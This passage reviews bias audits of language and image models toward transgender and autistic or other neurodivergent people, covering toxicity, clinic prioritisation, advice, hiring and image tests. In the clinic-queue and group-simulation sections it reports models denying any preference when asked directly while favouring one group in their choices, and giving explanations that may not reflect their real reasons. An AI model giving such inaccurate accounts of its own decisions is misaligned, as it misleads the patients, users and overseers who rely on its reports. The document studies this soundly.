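A model can use the right pronouns and still say something insulting, so a second part of TANGO tests what models write after a person discloses their gender identity. Ovalle and colleagues gave GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT openings that stated a person's name and identity, followed by "and", then ran each continuation through Perspective, a toxicity classifier. Perspective labelled 16% of the continuations toxic after "genderfluid", 11% after "genderqueer", 3% after "nonbinary" and 3% after "transgender", compared with 4% after "woman" and 0.5% after "man".

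On average, Perspective flagged 6% of the continuations for transgender and nonbinary identities as toxic, compared with 2% for "man" and "woman". But the rate for "transgender" was no higher than for "woman". The researchers sent Perspective only the text after the opening, so that the identity word in the opening would not raise the score. They also read 20 of the flagged continuations about transgender people and agreed that 19 were toxic.

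The continuations also referred to genitals, and almost 99% of those references came after a transgender or nonbinary identity. Seven of the nine identities tested were transgender or nonbinary, so a large majority would be expected, but not 99%. One OPT continuation stated what genitals a genderfluid person had and then called the person's gender fluidity "a bit of a stretch". All three models predate ChatGPT, and none had been trained, as chatbots are, to avoid saying certain things.

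### Answers to questions about transgender people

Chatbot users are more likely to ask a question than to type an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. In late 2023, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Llama 825 questions about transgender topics from the question-and-answer site Quora (*Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, 2025). Most of the answers were supportive, although most of the questions were hostile to transgender people. Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you*, which interviews the co-author Michael Ann DeVito, reports that about 12% of the answers were openly transphobic. In one case, the chatbot presented itself as a 60-year-old Black woman and gave a transphobic reply that had little to do with the question.

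The chatbots did well on simple questions, such as how to use they/them pronouns, but struggled with medical ones. Many supportive answers had subtler faults. Some relied on outdated ideas, and others summarized the evidence for gender-affirming care and then told users they had a right to disagree. Transgender members of the research team noticed some faults that cisgender members missed, but did not always agree with one another.

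This is a good reason to distrust any test that relies on cisgender raters or on a classifier trained on their labels. It also makes the result harder to check, since another team might disagree about which answers are cautious and which are transphobic. Scheuerman and colleagues object to answers that present all sides, while other people would call the supportive answers biased. The study also has no matching questions about another group, so it is not an audit in the strict sense. Chatbots in 2023 gave outdated and hedged answers on many medical and political topics, and without a comparison we can't tell whether their answers on transgender topics were worse.

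In the newsletter *Revealed*, Parsons (2026) reports a test of late-2026 chatbots by QueerAF, which covers LGBTQIA+ news, and Chloe Turner, a doctoral researcher who studies disinformation about transgender people. They drew 168 questions from a survey of QueerAF's readers and put each one to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Of the 504 answers, 94% contained at least one legal or medical term. Many of the terms were British, such as the Equality Act, the NHS and the Cass Review. When asked why some people are transgender, all three chatbots cited a mixture of biological and other factors. Turner argues that this supposedly neutral language treats transgender lives as something for doctors and courts to rule on.

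This kind of count can easily be high because a single term is enough, even in an answer of several paragraphs. Some of the questions were also about healthcare and policy, where a useful answer needs medical or legal terms. "Why are some people transgender?" is a question about causes, so a scientific answer is unsurprising. QueerAF also reports that the chatbots use this framing for questions about other topics, which is a more serious charge, but the 94% figure can't establish it because it pools all the questions. A stronger test would count only questions on history or personal experience, and would put the same questions about gay people to the same chatbots. The readers' questions are realistic, but they reflect the concerns of people who subscribe to such a newsletter. The result is consistent with what is known about training data, in which newspapers and academic journals are prominent.

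### Word associations

A chatbot may answer politely and still associate the word "transgender" with unpleasant things. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) devised a way to measure such associations using only the chatbot's output. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into categories. In their version, the chatbot gets a shuffled list of words and two group labels, and writes one label after each word.

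In the 2024 preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19. GPT-4 was among the biased models, although it scored almost perfectly on standard benchmarks. One benchmark asks questions about people without giving enough information to answer them, and GPT-4 correctly answered that it couldn't tell 98% of the time. None of the 21 stereotypes concerned transgender people. On sexual orientation, the bias favored gay people.

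Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, applied the test to the labels "transgender" and "cisgender". They used seven models (Llama 3 70B, plus the standard and the smaller "mini" or "Lite" versions of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and ran everything in English and Spanish. The words came from a list of prejudices that the team compiled in consultation with transgender people. Hirsch and colleagues sorted them into eight categories, such as morality, risk and appearance, each with about 15 positive and 15 negative words. In each of 50 rounds per category, the model labelled five words of each kind. The score is

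$$\text{Bias} = \frac{N_t}{N_t + P_t} + \frac{P_c}{N_c + P_c} - 1$$

where $N_t$ and $P_t$ are the numbers of negative and positive words that the model labelled "transgender", and $N_c$ and $P_c$ are the numbers that it labelled "cisgender". Suppose a model labels four negative and two positive words "transgender", and the remaining one negative and three positive words "cisgender". The first fraction is 4/6, or 0.67, the second is 3/4, or 0.75, and the score is 0.42. A model that gave every negative word to "transgender" and every positive word to "cisgender" would score 1. An even split gives 0, and the reverse pattern gives −1.

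Most of the scores were positive in both languages, and the bias was most consistent for appearance, risk and veracity. The result for risk is ambiguous because its negative words include "suicide", "assault" and "harassment", which a model could link to transgender people based on training text that describes them as victims. The result for veracity is harder to explain this way, since words such as "fake", "counterfeit" and "deceitful" match the accusation that transgender people deceive others about who they are. The score is also purely relative, so a model that readily describes cisgender people as honest gets the same result as one that readily describes transgender people as dishonest.

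Hirsch and colleagues then asked the models directly whether it is appropriate to assign positive characteristics to cisgender people and negative ones to transgender people. The models answered no in both languages, and several added that such generalizations are harmful.

### Who goes first at the clinic

Hirsch and colleagues also tested the models on a task in which, unlike in word labelling, bias could directly harm people. The models had to manage a clinic's queue by choosing which of two patients, one transgender and one cisgender, would go first. GPT-4o had generated 100 fictional patients, each with a name, age, sex recorded at birth and gender identity. The researchers drew 100 pairs and showed each pair in both orders, in case a model tended to pick whichever patient was listed first.

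Both OpenAI models and both Gemini models put the transgender patient first significantly more often for HIV treatment, tests for sexually transmitted infections and mental health crisis care. Most models favored the cisgender patient for gynecology, breast ultrasound, transvaginal ultrasound and mastectomy, though Grok 3 mini showed no significant bias. Most also favored the cisgender patient for prostate tests, with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite close to an even split. The results in Spanish were similar. But when the researchers asked the models whether they would prioritize one of two patients who differed only in being transgender or cisgender, all responded that they would treat both equally.

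In another version of the task, the models had to explain their choices. GPT-4o put a cisgender woman ahead of a transgender man at the gynecology clinic because she fit the "typical patient demographic". Llama 3 70B placed a transgender man second for an ultrasound, on the grounds that hormones or surgery might have lowered his risk. Hirsch and colleagues point out that medical guidelines recommend cancer screening for transgender people who have the relevant organs. They also caution that a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice.

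Hirsch and colleagues argue that how common a need is in a group does not determine how urgent it is for one patient, so the fact that nearly all gynecology patients are cisgender women does not justify the models' rankings. The test's setup makes this argument stronger than they suggest, because both patients are already in the queue. The rarity of transgender men at gynecology clinics helps predict who will turn up, but it is no reason to delay a man who already has an appointment for a scan. The same reasoning applies to HIV and mental health care, where the models move the transgender patient up a place because of a stereotype and the allocative harm falls on the cisgender patient.

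As a control, the researchers gave both patients in a pair symptoms of the same urgency. A doctor had listed ten symptoms for each service and rated them as high or low urgency. The biases shrank but did not disappear. This makes it less likely that the models chose by identity only because they had no other information, although identity clearly mattered more without clinical information.

Omar and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that language models recommended mental health assessments more often when a case carried certain LGBTQIA+ labels. Hirsch and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Chang and colleagues as evidence that anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias can lead to misdiagnosis and inappropriate recommendations. Results for LGBTQIA+ patients as a whole do not show how models treat transgender patients in particular, because the group also includes gay, lesbian and bisexual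 people.

### Why models pass direct questions and fail indirect ones

A question about whether it is acceptable to think badly of transgender people closely resembles the questions that developers use in training. Raters reward a firm "no", so the model learns to recognize this kind of question and give the approved answer. A shuffled list containing "sincerity", "forgery" and "hoax" does not resemble those questions, so the model relies more on which words appeared together in its pretraining data. The two tasks depend on different things that the model learned at different stages, so a hidden opinion is not needed to explain the results.

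If this explanation is right, a model should do better on the indirect test when it can work out what the test is about before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran Bai's word test on 15 stereotypes, with and without letting the model reason by writing out intermediate steps before it answered. With reasoning, the average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.1. For OpenAI, it fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but those scores come from two different models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.49, and Llama 3.3 stayed at 0.46.

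Apsel and Jones also tested words that are neutral in meaning but tend to appear alongside positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not reduce the models' bias on these words, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. More likely, some models detect a stereotype while reasoning and correct for it. Results changed most for well-known stereotypes, such as the link between race and guilt, and hardly changed for skin tone.

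None of the 15 stereotypes concerned transgender people, so Hirsch's explanation task is the closest evidence. Explaining their choices made several models more even-handed about gynecology and prostate appointments. It did not help with HIV or STI services, and for mental health it increased the preference for transgender patients. The explanations suggest why, since GPT-4o and Grok 3 both wrote that transgender people face particular challenges and might therefore need help more urgently. A model that checks its reasoning for prejudice may well accept this argument because it sounds considerate.

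Training against bias may contribute to it. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues argue that alignment training, which developers use to make models behave in line with human values, increases implicit racial bias by making models less aware of race. Whether the same happens with gender identity is an open question.

### Forced choices and real use

The appointment task allows only two answers, so the model can't ask who has waited longer, suggest tossing a coin or decline to choose. This makes small preferences look large, because a model generally writes the answer it scores as most likely, and a slight preference for one kind of patient can decide nearly every pair. The share of appointments that goes to each group shows how consistent a preference is, but not how strong it is or how much clinical information it would take to override it.

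Hirsch and colleagues argue that such ties do occur, for instance when two people want a slot freed by a cancellation. That is true, but a clinic's software would normally have a referral, a date and some symptoms for each person, and it might not have their gender identity. The symptom control is closer to that situation, and the bias was smaller there.

Most uses of a chatbot also involve one person at a time. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to follow stereotypes when it had to divide two roles between two people. It was less biased when it judged one person and answered yes or no, though it approved of female students studying science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. Forcing a model to choose between people is therefore a good way to detect a bias but a poor way to predict how often that bias will affect someone.

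The word test predicts decisions only loosely. Bai and colleagues found that when GPT-4's word score rose by one point, the odds of a discriminatory decision rose by a factor of about 2.7. One point is the full range from no bias to maximum bias, and GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its first answer could have influenced its second. Hirsch and colleagues rely on this link to draw conclusions about appointments from word associations, but they do not test it for transgender people. A more realistic experiment would give a model one referral letter at a time, with and without a line stating that the patient is transgender, and compare the urgency it assigns.

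## Controlled tests of text generators on autistic and other neurodivergent people

A chatbot makes a mistake when it calls a xe/xem user "he", but a change in its advice after a user writes "I am autistic" is harder to judge, because people who mention their autism usually want the answer to take it into account. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a disclosure changes the output and determine whether the change helps.

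### Advice after a disclosure

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested how disclosing autism affects the advice that language models give. They took 12 stereotypes documented in earlier research, for example that autistic people are introverted, obsessive, dangerous or uninterested in romance, and wrote a dilemma for each in the form "Should I do A or B?" For introversion, a tired user asks whether to decline after-work drinks or join the team. For obsessiveness, a user asks whether to suggest a favorite film they have seen ten times or try a friend's choice. Six models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, for a total of 120 scenarios per stereotype.

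The same six models gave the advice: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Each model answered every scenario ten times in each of four conditions. The user gave no personal information, disclosed autism, claimed the stereotyped trait ("introverted") or claimed its opposite ("extroverted"). This produced about 345,000 responses.

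The two trait conditions check that the scenarios work. If a model gives introverts and extroverts the same advice about the drinks, its advice to autistic users can't show whether it assumes they are introverted. The trait changed the advice significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Four of the other eight involved the stereotype that autistic people are mean.

Wohn and colleagues measured the effect of disclosure with a relative gap:

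$$\Delta_{AT-NA} = \frac{|P_{AT} - P_{NA}|}{\max(P_{AT}, P_{NA})}$$

Here $P_{AT}$ is the share of responses that recommend a given option when the user discloses autism, and $P_{NA}$ is the share when the user doesn't. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining the invitation in 892 of 1,200 responses (74.3%) after a disclosure and in 186 (15.5%) without one. Dividing the difference of 58.8 percentage points by 74.3 gives a gap of 0.79, the largest in the study.

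A weakness of the formula is that its result depends on which of the two options one counts. Counting Claude's responses that advised users to join their colleagues gives a gap of 0.70 instead of 0.79. The choice matters much more in the film scenarios. Gemini recommended the familiar favorite 64% of the time without a disclosure and 95% with one, a gap of 0.33, but its recommendations to try something new fell from 36% to 5%, a gap of 0.86. Wohn and colleagues' finding that disclosure influenced Gemini the least, on average, therefore depends partly on which options they counted. The plain percentages are a safer guide. This table shows how often each model advised declining an invitation.

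| Model | No disclosure | Autistic | Introverted | Extroverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.5% | 74.3% | 56.3% | 5.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.6% | 84.1% | 50.2% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.3% | 76.8% | 54.2% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.2% | 74.1% | 74.1% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 44.2% | 74.6% | 54.8% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.7% | 61.3% | 40.9% | 17.1% |

Five of the six models told autistic users to stay away more often than they told users who called themselves introverted, shy or antisocial. The models evidently associated "autistic" with more than a dislike of company.

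Disclosure shifted the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations, and 22 of those involved four stereotypes: introverted, obsessive, aromantic and dangerous. The shifts were large for invitations and trying new things, and smaller for dating and confrontation. Llama, for example, recommended going on a date 51% of the time without a disclosure and 31% with one. Each condition had 1,200 responses, so even a modest shift could be statistically significant, such as Gemini's drop from 61% to 56% in advising users to confront someone. Disclosure had almost no effect in the scenarios about intelligence, meanness and honesty, although Brandsen and colleagues had found a negative association between autism and honesty in encoders.

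The label "dangerous" is misleading, because disclosing autism made Llama and DeepSeek less likely to recommend confrontation, while both were more likely to recommend it to users who called themselves dangerous than to users who called themselves calm. Their advice to autistic users seems to reflect a different stereotype, that autistic people should be kept out of trouble.

### Why stereotypes explain only part of the shift

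Wohn and colleagues tested whether the models treated "autistic" as a synonym for the stereotyped trait by comparing how much each description changed the advice in each scenario. If they did, the scenarios in which "introverted" changed the advice most should also be those in which "autistic" did. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Some correlations were fairly high, such as 0.60 for Gemini on obsessiveness and 0.55 for Claude on introversion, but the averages for each model ranged from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek. The researchers conclude that something besides stereotypes drives much of the change. They suggest a general preference for low-risk advice and a tendency to tell users what the model assumes they want to hear.

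That may be right, but the low correlations are weak evidence for it. Each scenario had only ten responses per condition, so the effect measured in any one scenario is largely noise. Noise pulls a correlation toward zero even when the underlying relationship is strong.

The prompts introduced the disclosure with the words "I have the following attribute", which implies that the attribute matters to the question. A model might also give more cautious answers after any mention of a medical condition. A more useful control would run the same scenarios with "I have asthma" to show how much of the shift is specific to autism.

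### What autistic readers made of the advice

Wohn and colleagues also interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. Wohn, who conducted the interviews, is autistic and told participants so at the start. Each participant saw three charts showing how disclosure changed the models' recommendations, each with a reason a model had generated for its choice. Participants then compared three pairs of free-form answers, written with and without a disclosure.

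Participants disagreed sharply. One was furious about advice not to ask someone out, while another thought it made sense in the situation. One welcomed cautious advice because pushing too hard could lead to burnout, but another complained that such advice is "keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some participants called the advice infantilizing, and one said it "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics." The same person could also find one answer helpful and the next patronizing.

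Participants were more positive about the style. Several liked the concrete, step-by-step suggestions in the answers to autistic users, and one described the ordinary answers as "word vomit". Others found the tone clinical or thought it condescending to assume that autistic people need extra instructions. Only one participant said they would not disclose their autism when asking a chatbot for personal advice. Several would rather describe particular traits or needs than use the label alone, and one recommended asking the question both ways and comparing the answers.

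Participants responded more harshly to the charts than to the written answers. One assumed that the model's reasoning was condescending but changed their mind after reading its explanation, which cited the autistic person's comfort. The charts may have made reasonable advice look bad, or the explanation may have made a stereotype sound considerate. The researchers selected the examples, and with only 11 participants, the study can show that opinions vary but not how common each one is.

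### When a changed answer is an accommodation

Wohn and colleagues point out that it would be strange for a chatbot to ignore a user's disclosure of autism altogether. Some difference between its answers with and without the disclosure is therefore reasonable, and even a large difference doesn't prove bias. The answers without a disclosure aren't a neutral standard either, since Claude told tired users who didn't mention autism to go out for the evening about 85% of the time, which many people of any neurotype might find pushy.

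Advice that takes a user's autism into account is an accommodation if it responds to the person, and a stereotype if it responds only to the label. Noise and small talk exhaust some autistic people, so a model that knows only that a user is autistic has a fair reason to take their tiredness more seriously. That reason is a poor one for telling them to stay home if they have just said that they enjoy these evenings and always feel better afterwards. Researchers could test this by adding such a sentence to the prompt. If the model still advised staying home, it would be putting the stereotype ahead of what the user had said, whereas a switch to recommending going would suggest it had used autism to guess because it lacked better information. Hirsch and colleagues similarly added symptoms to their clinic appointments, and the bias shrank. The scenarios in Wohn's study don't vary such details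 independently of the disclosure.

As in the clinic test, the models had to pick one of two options, so they couldn't ask what makes the evenings tiring or suggest going for half an hour. Wohn and colleagues acknowledge that the forced choice and the model-written scenarios are artificial.

Wohn and colleagues call for a large collection of autistic and neurotypical people's ratings of chatbot answers. This could settle some of the debate by showing how many autistic people want more cautious advice, and in which situations. But suppose 70% did. A cautious default would still be wrong for the other 30%, and ratings can't determine how much their interests should count. Ratings also record only how people feel when they read an answer. Someone who asks about every invitation, and is told each time that it is fine to stay home, may like every answer but become lonelier over the year. Researchers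 would have to follow users over time to detect that.

### Autistic characters in a simulated group project

The way a model writes autistic characters can also reveal its assumptions about autism. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which GPT-4o-mini played four college students in a dormitory. The students had one afternoon to agree on a topic and format for a group assignment. In each run, one student was autistic and the other three knew it. Each character was the autistic student in 30 runs, for 120 runs in all. After each conversation between two characters, the researchers questioned the model in both roles.

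When playing a non-autistic student, the model reported difficulties after 58.2% of conversations with an autistic student, compared with 43.2% with another non-autistic student. But when asked whether the partner's autism caused difficulties, it answered yes only 34.9% of the time. This resembles the results for transgender patients, where models denied a preference when asked directly but showed one in their choices. When playing an autistic student, the model reported difficulties caused by the partner not being autistic 75.5% of the time.

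In the written answers, the non-autistic students offered help, checked on the autistic student's progress and explained complicated ideas more simply. The autistic students were grateful, and sometimes wanted more acknowledgment of their needs. Park and colleagues conclude that the model represents autistic people as socially dependent. They contrast this with the "double empathy problem", an autistic researcher's term for the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, so the difficulty does not lie with the autistic person alone.

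The higher rate of difficulties is not in itself a stereotype, because the double empathy problem also predicts that mixed conversations will be harder. The one-sided division of labor is better evidence, but the non-autistic characters were asked whether they had treated the autistic one differently because of autism, which encouraged that pattern. The study also has no comparison trait, and a student described as shy or new to the country might have received the same anxious kindness. The statistical test treats all 1,336 answers about difficulties as independent, although earlier conversations in a run influenced later ones, so the result is less certain than the test suggests.

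Park led an earlier study of fictional people, or personas, published in 2025. According to Wohn and colleagues, the models created several personas and then chose one to make autistic, relying partly on stereotypes about demographics and occupations. The study found that ChatGPT emphasized the value of diversity but also presented autism as a deficit, a contradiction Park and colleagues call a "bias paradox".

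### Rewriting posts in an autistic voice

*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) used 2,120 sentences from a Reddit dataset that Rizvi had helped build to study ableism. Ten models rewrote each sentence twice, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person addressing other neurotypical people. The neurotypical version is a useful control because any rewrite changes the original somewhat. The researchers call the source material autistic discourse, but it includes insults aimed at autistic people, and it isn't obvious what a faithful "autistic" version of those would be.

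After excluding three models that mostly failed to do the task, Rizvi and colleagues compared 13,274 pairs of rewrites. The neurotypical versions shared slightly more words with the original, scoring 0.019 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The two versions preserved the original's meaning equally well. Both made the tone more positive by about 0.30 on a scale from −1 (fully negative) to 1 (fully positive), differing by 0.010. Differences of this size are statistically significant because there were so many pairs, but they are too small for a reader to notice.

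Some models behaved oddly in ways the averages don't show. When rewriting for autistic readers, Mistral NeMo often returned only the words "Rewritten Sentence:". Gemma 3 and one of the DeepSeek models described the task instead of doing it. Dolphin Mistral, a model whose developer removed much of its safety training, invented new content. It turned one sarcastic sentence about an annoying autistic person into a bland social encounter for neurotypical readers and a list of grievances for autistic readers.

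Rizvi and colleagues also report that most models wrote nearly the same thing for both audiences. The average similarity was 0.66, where 1 means identical in meaning, and Mistral NeMo reached 0.86. These scores are hard to interpret because two outputs that begin with the same heading will score as similar whatever follows. Mistral NeMo's score also conflicts with the claim that it left only the autistic version blank. An empty heading and a proper paraphrase should not be that similar, so many of its neurotypical versions were probably empty too.

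Rizvi and colleagues blame safety training for these failures, but they compared different models rather than the same model before and after such training. The models were also small, with at most 20 billion weights. The prompts told the models to save the results as a spreadsheet, which a model without file access can't do. Words such as "excel" turned up in the rewrites, and the researchers concede that they can't separate the effect of this instruction from that of training.

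Nearly 15,000 pairs were too many for people to read, so three additional models analyzed them. Each model wrote a statement of its assumptions about autism, sorted the rewrites into themes and produced a list of categories. One of the three then merged the lists. Only one model identified the medical model as a separate theme, and only one identified systemic ableism. Merging the lists would not reveal any theme that all three models missed.

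A small comparison of language models with two autistic annotators suggests that models may be least reliable at analyzing text that assumes knowledge from inside the autistic community. One Reddit user had asked, "Was autism speak good back in the day". The annotators recognized a sincere question about Autism Speaks, an organization that many autistic people oppose, but Mistral NeMo took it to be about the way autistic people talk. When a user told a funny story about their mother refusing to accept their autism, a DeepSeek model classified it as ableist. The comparison covers only 15 sentences, so it can illustrate these errors but not show how common they are.

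### Beliefs about autism

Some claims about autism are false, and testing models on these avoids having to decide what a good answer is. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, gave 178 people in Spain a questionnaire of 18 myths, such as "Autistic people have no empathy", and 10 facts. They gave the same statements to the versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini available in May 2025. The paper reports an error rate of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models, and concludes that models perpetuate myths about autism more than humans do.

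The numbers don't support this conclusion. The paper lists how many people agreed with each statement, and those figures imply an average error rate of about 24%, not 36.2%. Its description of the method suggests that the reported rates may be average agreement with all the statements, true and false together. In that case, someone who answered everything correctly would have an "error rate" of 36%, because 10 of the 28 statements are true. The paper doesn't give the models' scores on individual statements, so readers can't check this.

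An error rate above 40% would also mean that leading models of 2025 did little better than guessing on statements such as "All autistic people are the same", yet the paper says they did well at rejecting that one. It says the models were weakest on myths about autistic people's emotions and relationships. That would fit what is known about clinical training data, but checking it requires the same missing scores. For now, the study is not good evidence that chatbots are worse informed about autism than the public.

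### Hiring

Accommodation is simpler in hiring. A recruiter may need to know about a candidate's disability to arrange an interview properly, but the disability is no reason to rank that candidate below someone equally qualified.

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, a now-outdated model, for disability bias. The researchers used the résumé of a graduate student on their team who had already passed a recruiter's first screening for the job. A second version added four items connected with a disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organization. GPT-4 ranked the two versions ten times for each disability. The researchers then repeated the test with a customized GPT-4 instructed to value diversity and disability justice.

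| Disability in the longer résumé | Ranked first by GPT-4 | Ranked first by the customized version |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Unspecified disability | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The longer résumé was stronger and should have won every time. The autism version did worst, losing all ten trials, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if each résumé had an equal chance of winning. GPT-4's output described the autistic candidate as showing less leadership, although that résumé had an additional leadership award. Extra awards unrelated to disability did not hurt a résumé in the team's other tests, so length alone doesn't explain the result. The increase from 0 to 3 wins out of ten under the new instructions could be chance.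 The study used only one résumé and one job, so it shows that GPT-4 could penalize a mention of autism but not how often it would do so across real applications.

In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) examined how models treat applicants' answers to a disability question on a form. Among equally qualified candidates, models favored those who stated that they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. This result is for disability in general. If it also holds for neurodivergent applicants, an autistic person who declines to answer would still be at a disadvantage, and could avoid it only by giving a false answer.

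For *ABLEIST* (2025), Phutane, Jung and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write conversations between two hiring managers about an applicant for a job as a teacher or software engineer. The applicant was blind, had cerebral palsy or was autistic, and some profiles added a gender, nationality or caste. The models wrote 2,820 conversations based on 47 profiles. The team defined eight kinds of harm with the help of disabled experts, labelled 165 conversations by hand, and used GPT-5 to label the rest.

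At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, but the definitions of harm are broad enough to include the remark that "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else", which a well-meaning manager might make. The rate was 43.3% even for candidates with no stated identity, so the labels must cover a good deal that has nothing to do with disability. The differences between disabilities are more informative. Autistic candidates received significantly more "superhumanization", or claims of extraordinary ability. Gemini credited one with intense focus and pattern recognition, and suggested that the company might be getting "someone who writes bug-free code."

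This is the opposite of GPT-4's low rankings, but both involve judging skills from a diagnosis. The flattering judgment can still hurt an autistic programmer who writes ordinary code with the usual bugs, or one who applies for a job that calls for tact. Phutane and colleagues ran four widely used toxicity detectors, including Perspective, on the conversations, and none flagged anything. Such detectors are designed to detect abuse, and these conversations were polite.

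The study is also relevant to people who are both transgender and neurodivergent. Disabled transgender candidates received more "tokenism", which means valuing someone mainly for what they add to diversity figures, than disabled men did. The effect was small, and the comparison combines autism with blindness and cerebral palsy. No profile described a transgender candidate without a disability, so the study can't test Parks's claim that the two biases amplify each other.

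### ADHD, dyslexia and Tourette syndrome

Nearly all of this evidence is about autism. None of the tests of advice, rewriting, simulated teamwork or hiring described above examined ADHD, dyslexia or Tourette syndrome separately. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) calls bias against disabled people more broadly "underexamined" in research on hiring tools.

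*Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) describes a test of whether GPT-4o links ADHD to one gender more than another. The test uses gendered words and first names, covers the inattentive, hyperactive-impulsive and combined types, and compares the model's answers with the gender balance in clinical data. Clinical data is a flawed benchmark because clinicians have a history of uneven diagnosis. If they overlook ADHD in women, a model that matches their figures will have the same bias.

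*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska et al., 2026) compared people's and models' decisions about allocating support for neurodevelopmental disorders, a category that includes autism, ADHD and Tourette syndrome. Neither people nor models were significantly susceptible to anchoring, an error in which an initial figure skews a later estimate, or to representativeness, in which someone judges a case by its resemblance to a typical one. The researchers argue that, besides testing for such errors, evaluators should examine what idea of neurodiversity a system applies when it decides who needs help.

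The nearest evidence on dyslexia comes from an older kind of hiring software, which scored candidates' performance and did not generate text. Glazko and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kassier and colleagues of an interactive job assessment taken by 400,000 people. The study compared candidates who used accommodations for dyslexia, ADHD or color blindness with those who did not, and found that the developers' methods for preventing unequal results worked.

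Replacing "autistic" with "dyslexic" in the autism tests would not be enough, because many dyslexic people never mention the condition to a chatbot, though their spelling may show it. A suitable audit would send the same question with and without typical dyslexic misspellings and check whether the model answers the misspelled version more simply or less accurately. For Tourette syndrome, a test might ask a model to write a story about someone with the condition and count how often the character swears uncontrollably, a symptom that only a minority of people with Tourette syndrome have.

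## Tests of image generators

Researchers test image generators by adding an identity word like "autistic" or "transgender" to a prompt and looking at what else changes in the picture, such as the person's clothes, companions or mood. A picture has to show these identities visually or leave them out, whereas a story can simply state them.

### Pictures of transgender and nonbinary people

In a 2023 paper, Ungless and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how image generators depict transgender and nonbinary people. They put terms such as "transgender woman" and "nonbinary person" into ten templates. Five were bare phrases, and five came from real web captions, including one about a person at a corporate event. They ran each of the 231 resulting prompts four times on DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Six annotators labelled 984 of the images.

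Some prompts used only "man", "woman" or "person" as a comparison. Nudity, including bare torsos, appeared in 12% of the images for transgender terms and 14% of those for "two-spirit", a term some Indigenous North Americans use for gender-diverse people. Both rates were significantly higher than for the comparison prompts. Flags appeared in 18% of the images for "queer" and 12% of those for transgender terms, and 28% of the images for nonbinary terms contained symbols or lettering. The models often drew "two-spirit" as two people.

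Prompts containing "cisgender" produced nudity 8% of the time, and the researchers suspect that the models were reacting to "gender" inside the word. If so, part of the effect comes from the vocabulary of gender identity rather than from the prompt describing a transgender person.

The researchers also had the impression that the models often gave transgender women beards or muscular frames, but they didn't count these features. Some transgender women do look like that, and the researchers object only to the lack of any other kind of picture. The percentages are limited because they pool three models of very different quality, all now obsolete. Much of the nudity came from Stable Diffusion.

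### Reactions to the proposed fixes

The team also surveyed 35 people who were not cisgender and asked them to rate seven ways a model could handle identity terms, from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 7 (extremely satisfied).

| Proposal | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Train on more images of non-cisgender people | 5.3 |
| Change nothing | 3.5 |
| Warn that the image might be offensive | 3.0 |
| Ignore non-cisgender terms but add a flag, pin or symbol | 2.8 |
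| Ignore non-cisgender terms and tell the user | 2.7 |
| Ignore all gender terms | 2.5 |
| Ignore non-cisgender terms | 2.0 |

Every proposal except more training data scored lower than doing nothing, although most respondents disliked the existing images. The survey didn't ask about refusing prompts altogether, but Ungless and colleagues infer that respondents would have rejected that too, which is plausible given their reaction to milder measures. In follow-up interviews with four respondents, one said that "not being represented is a way to quash us". Ungless had not expected such strong feelings, according to Queer in AI's *Don't ask DALL-E to Draw Trans People* (2023).

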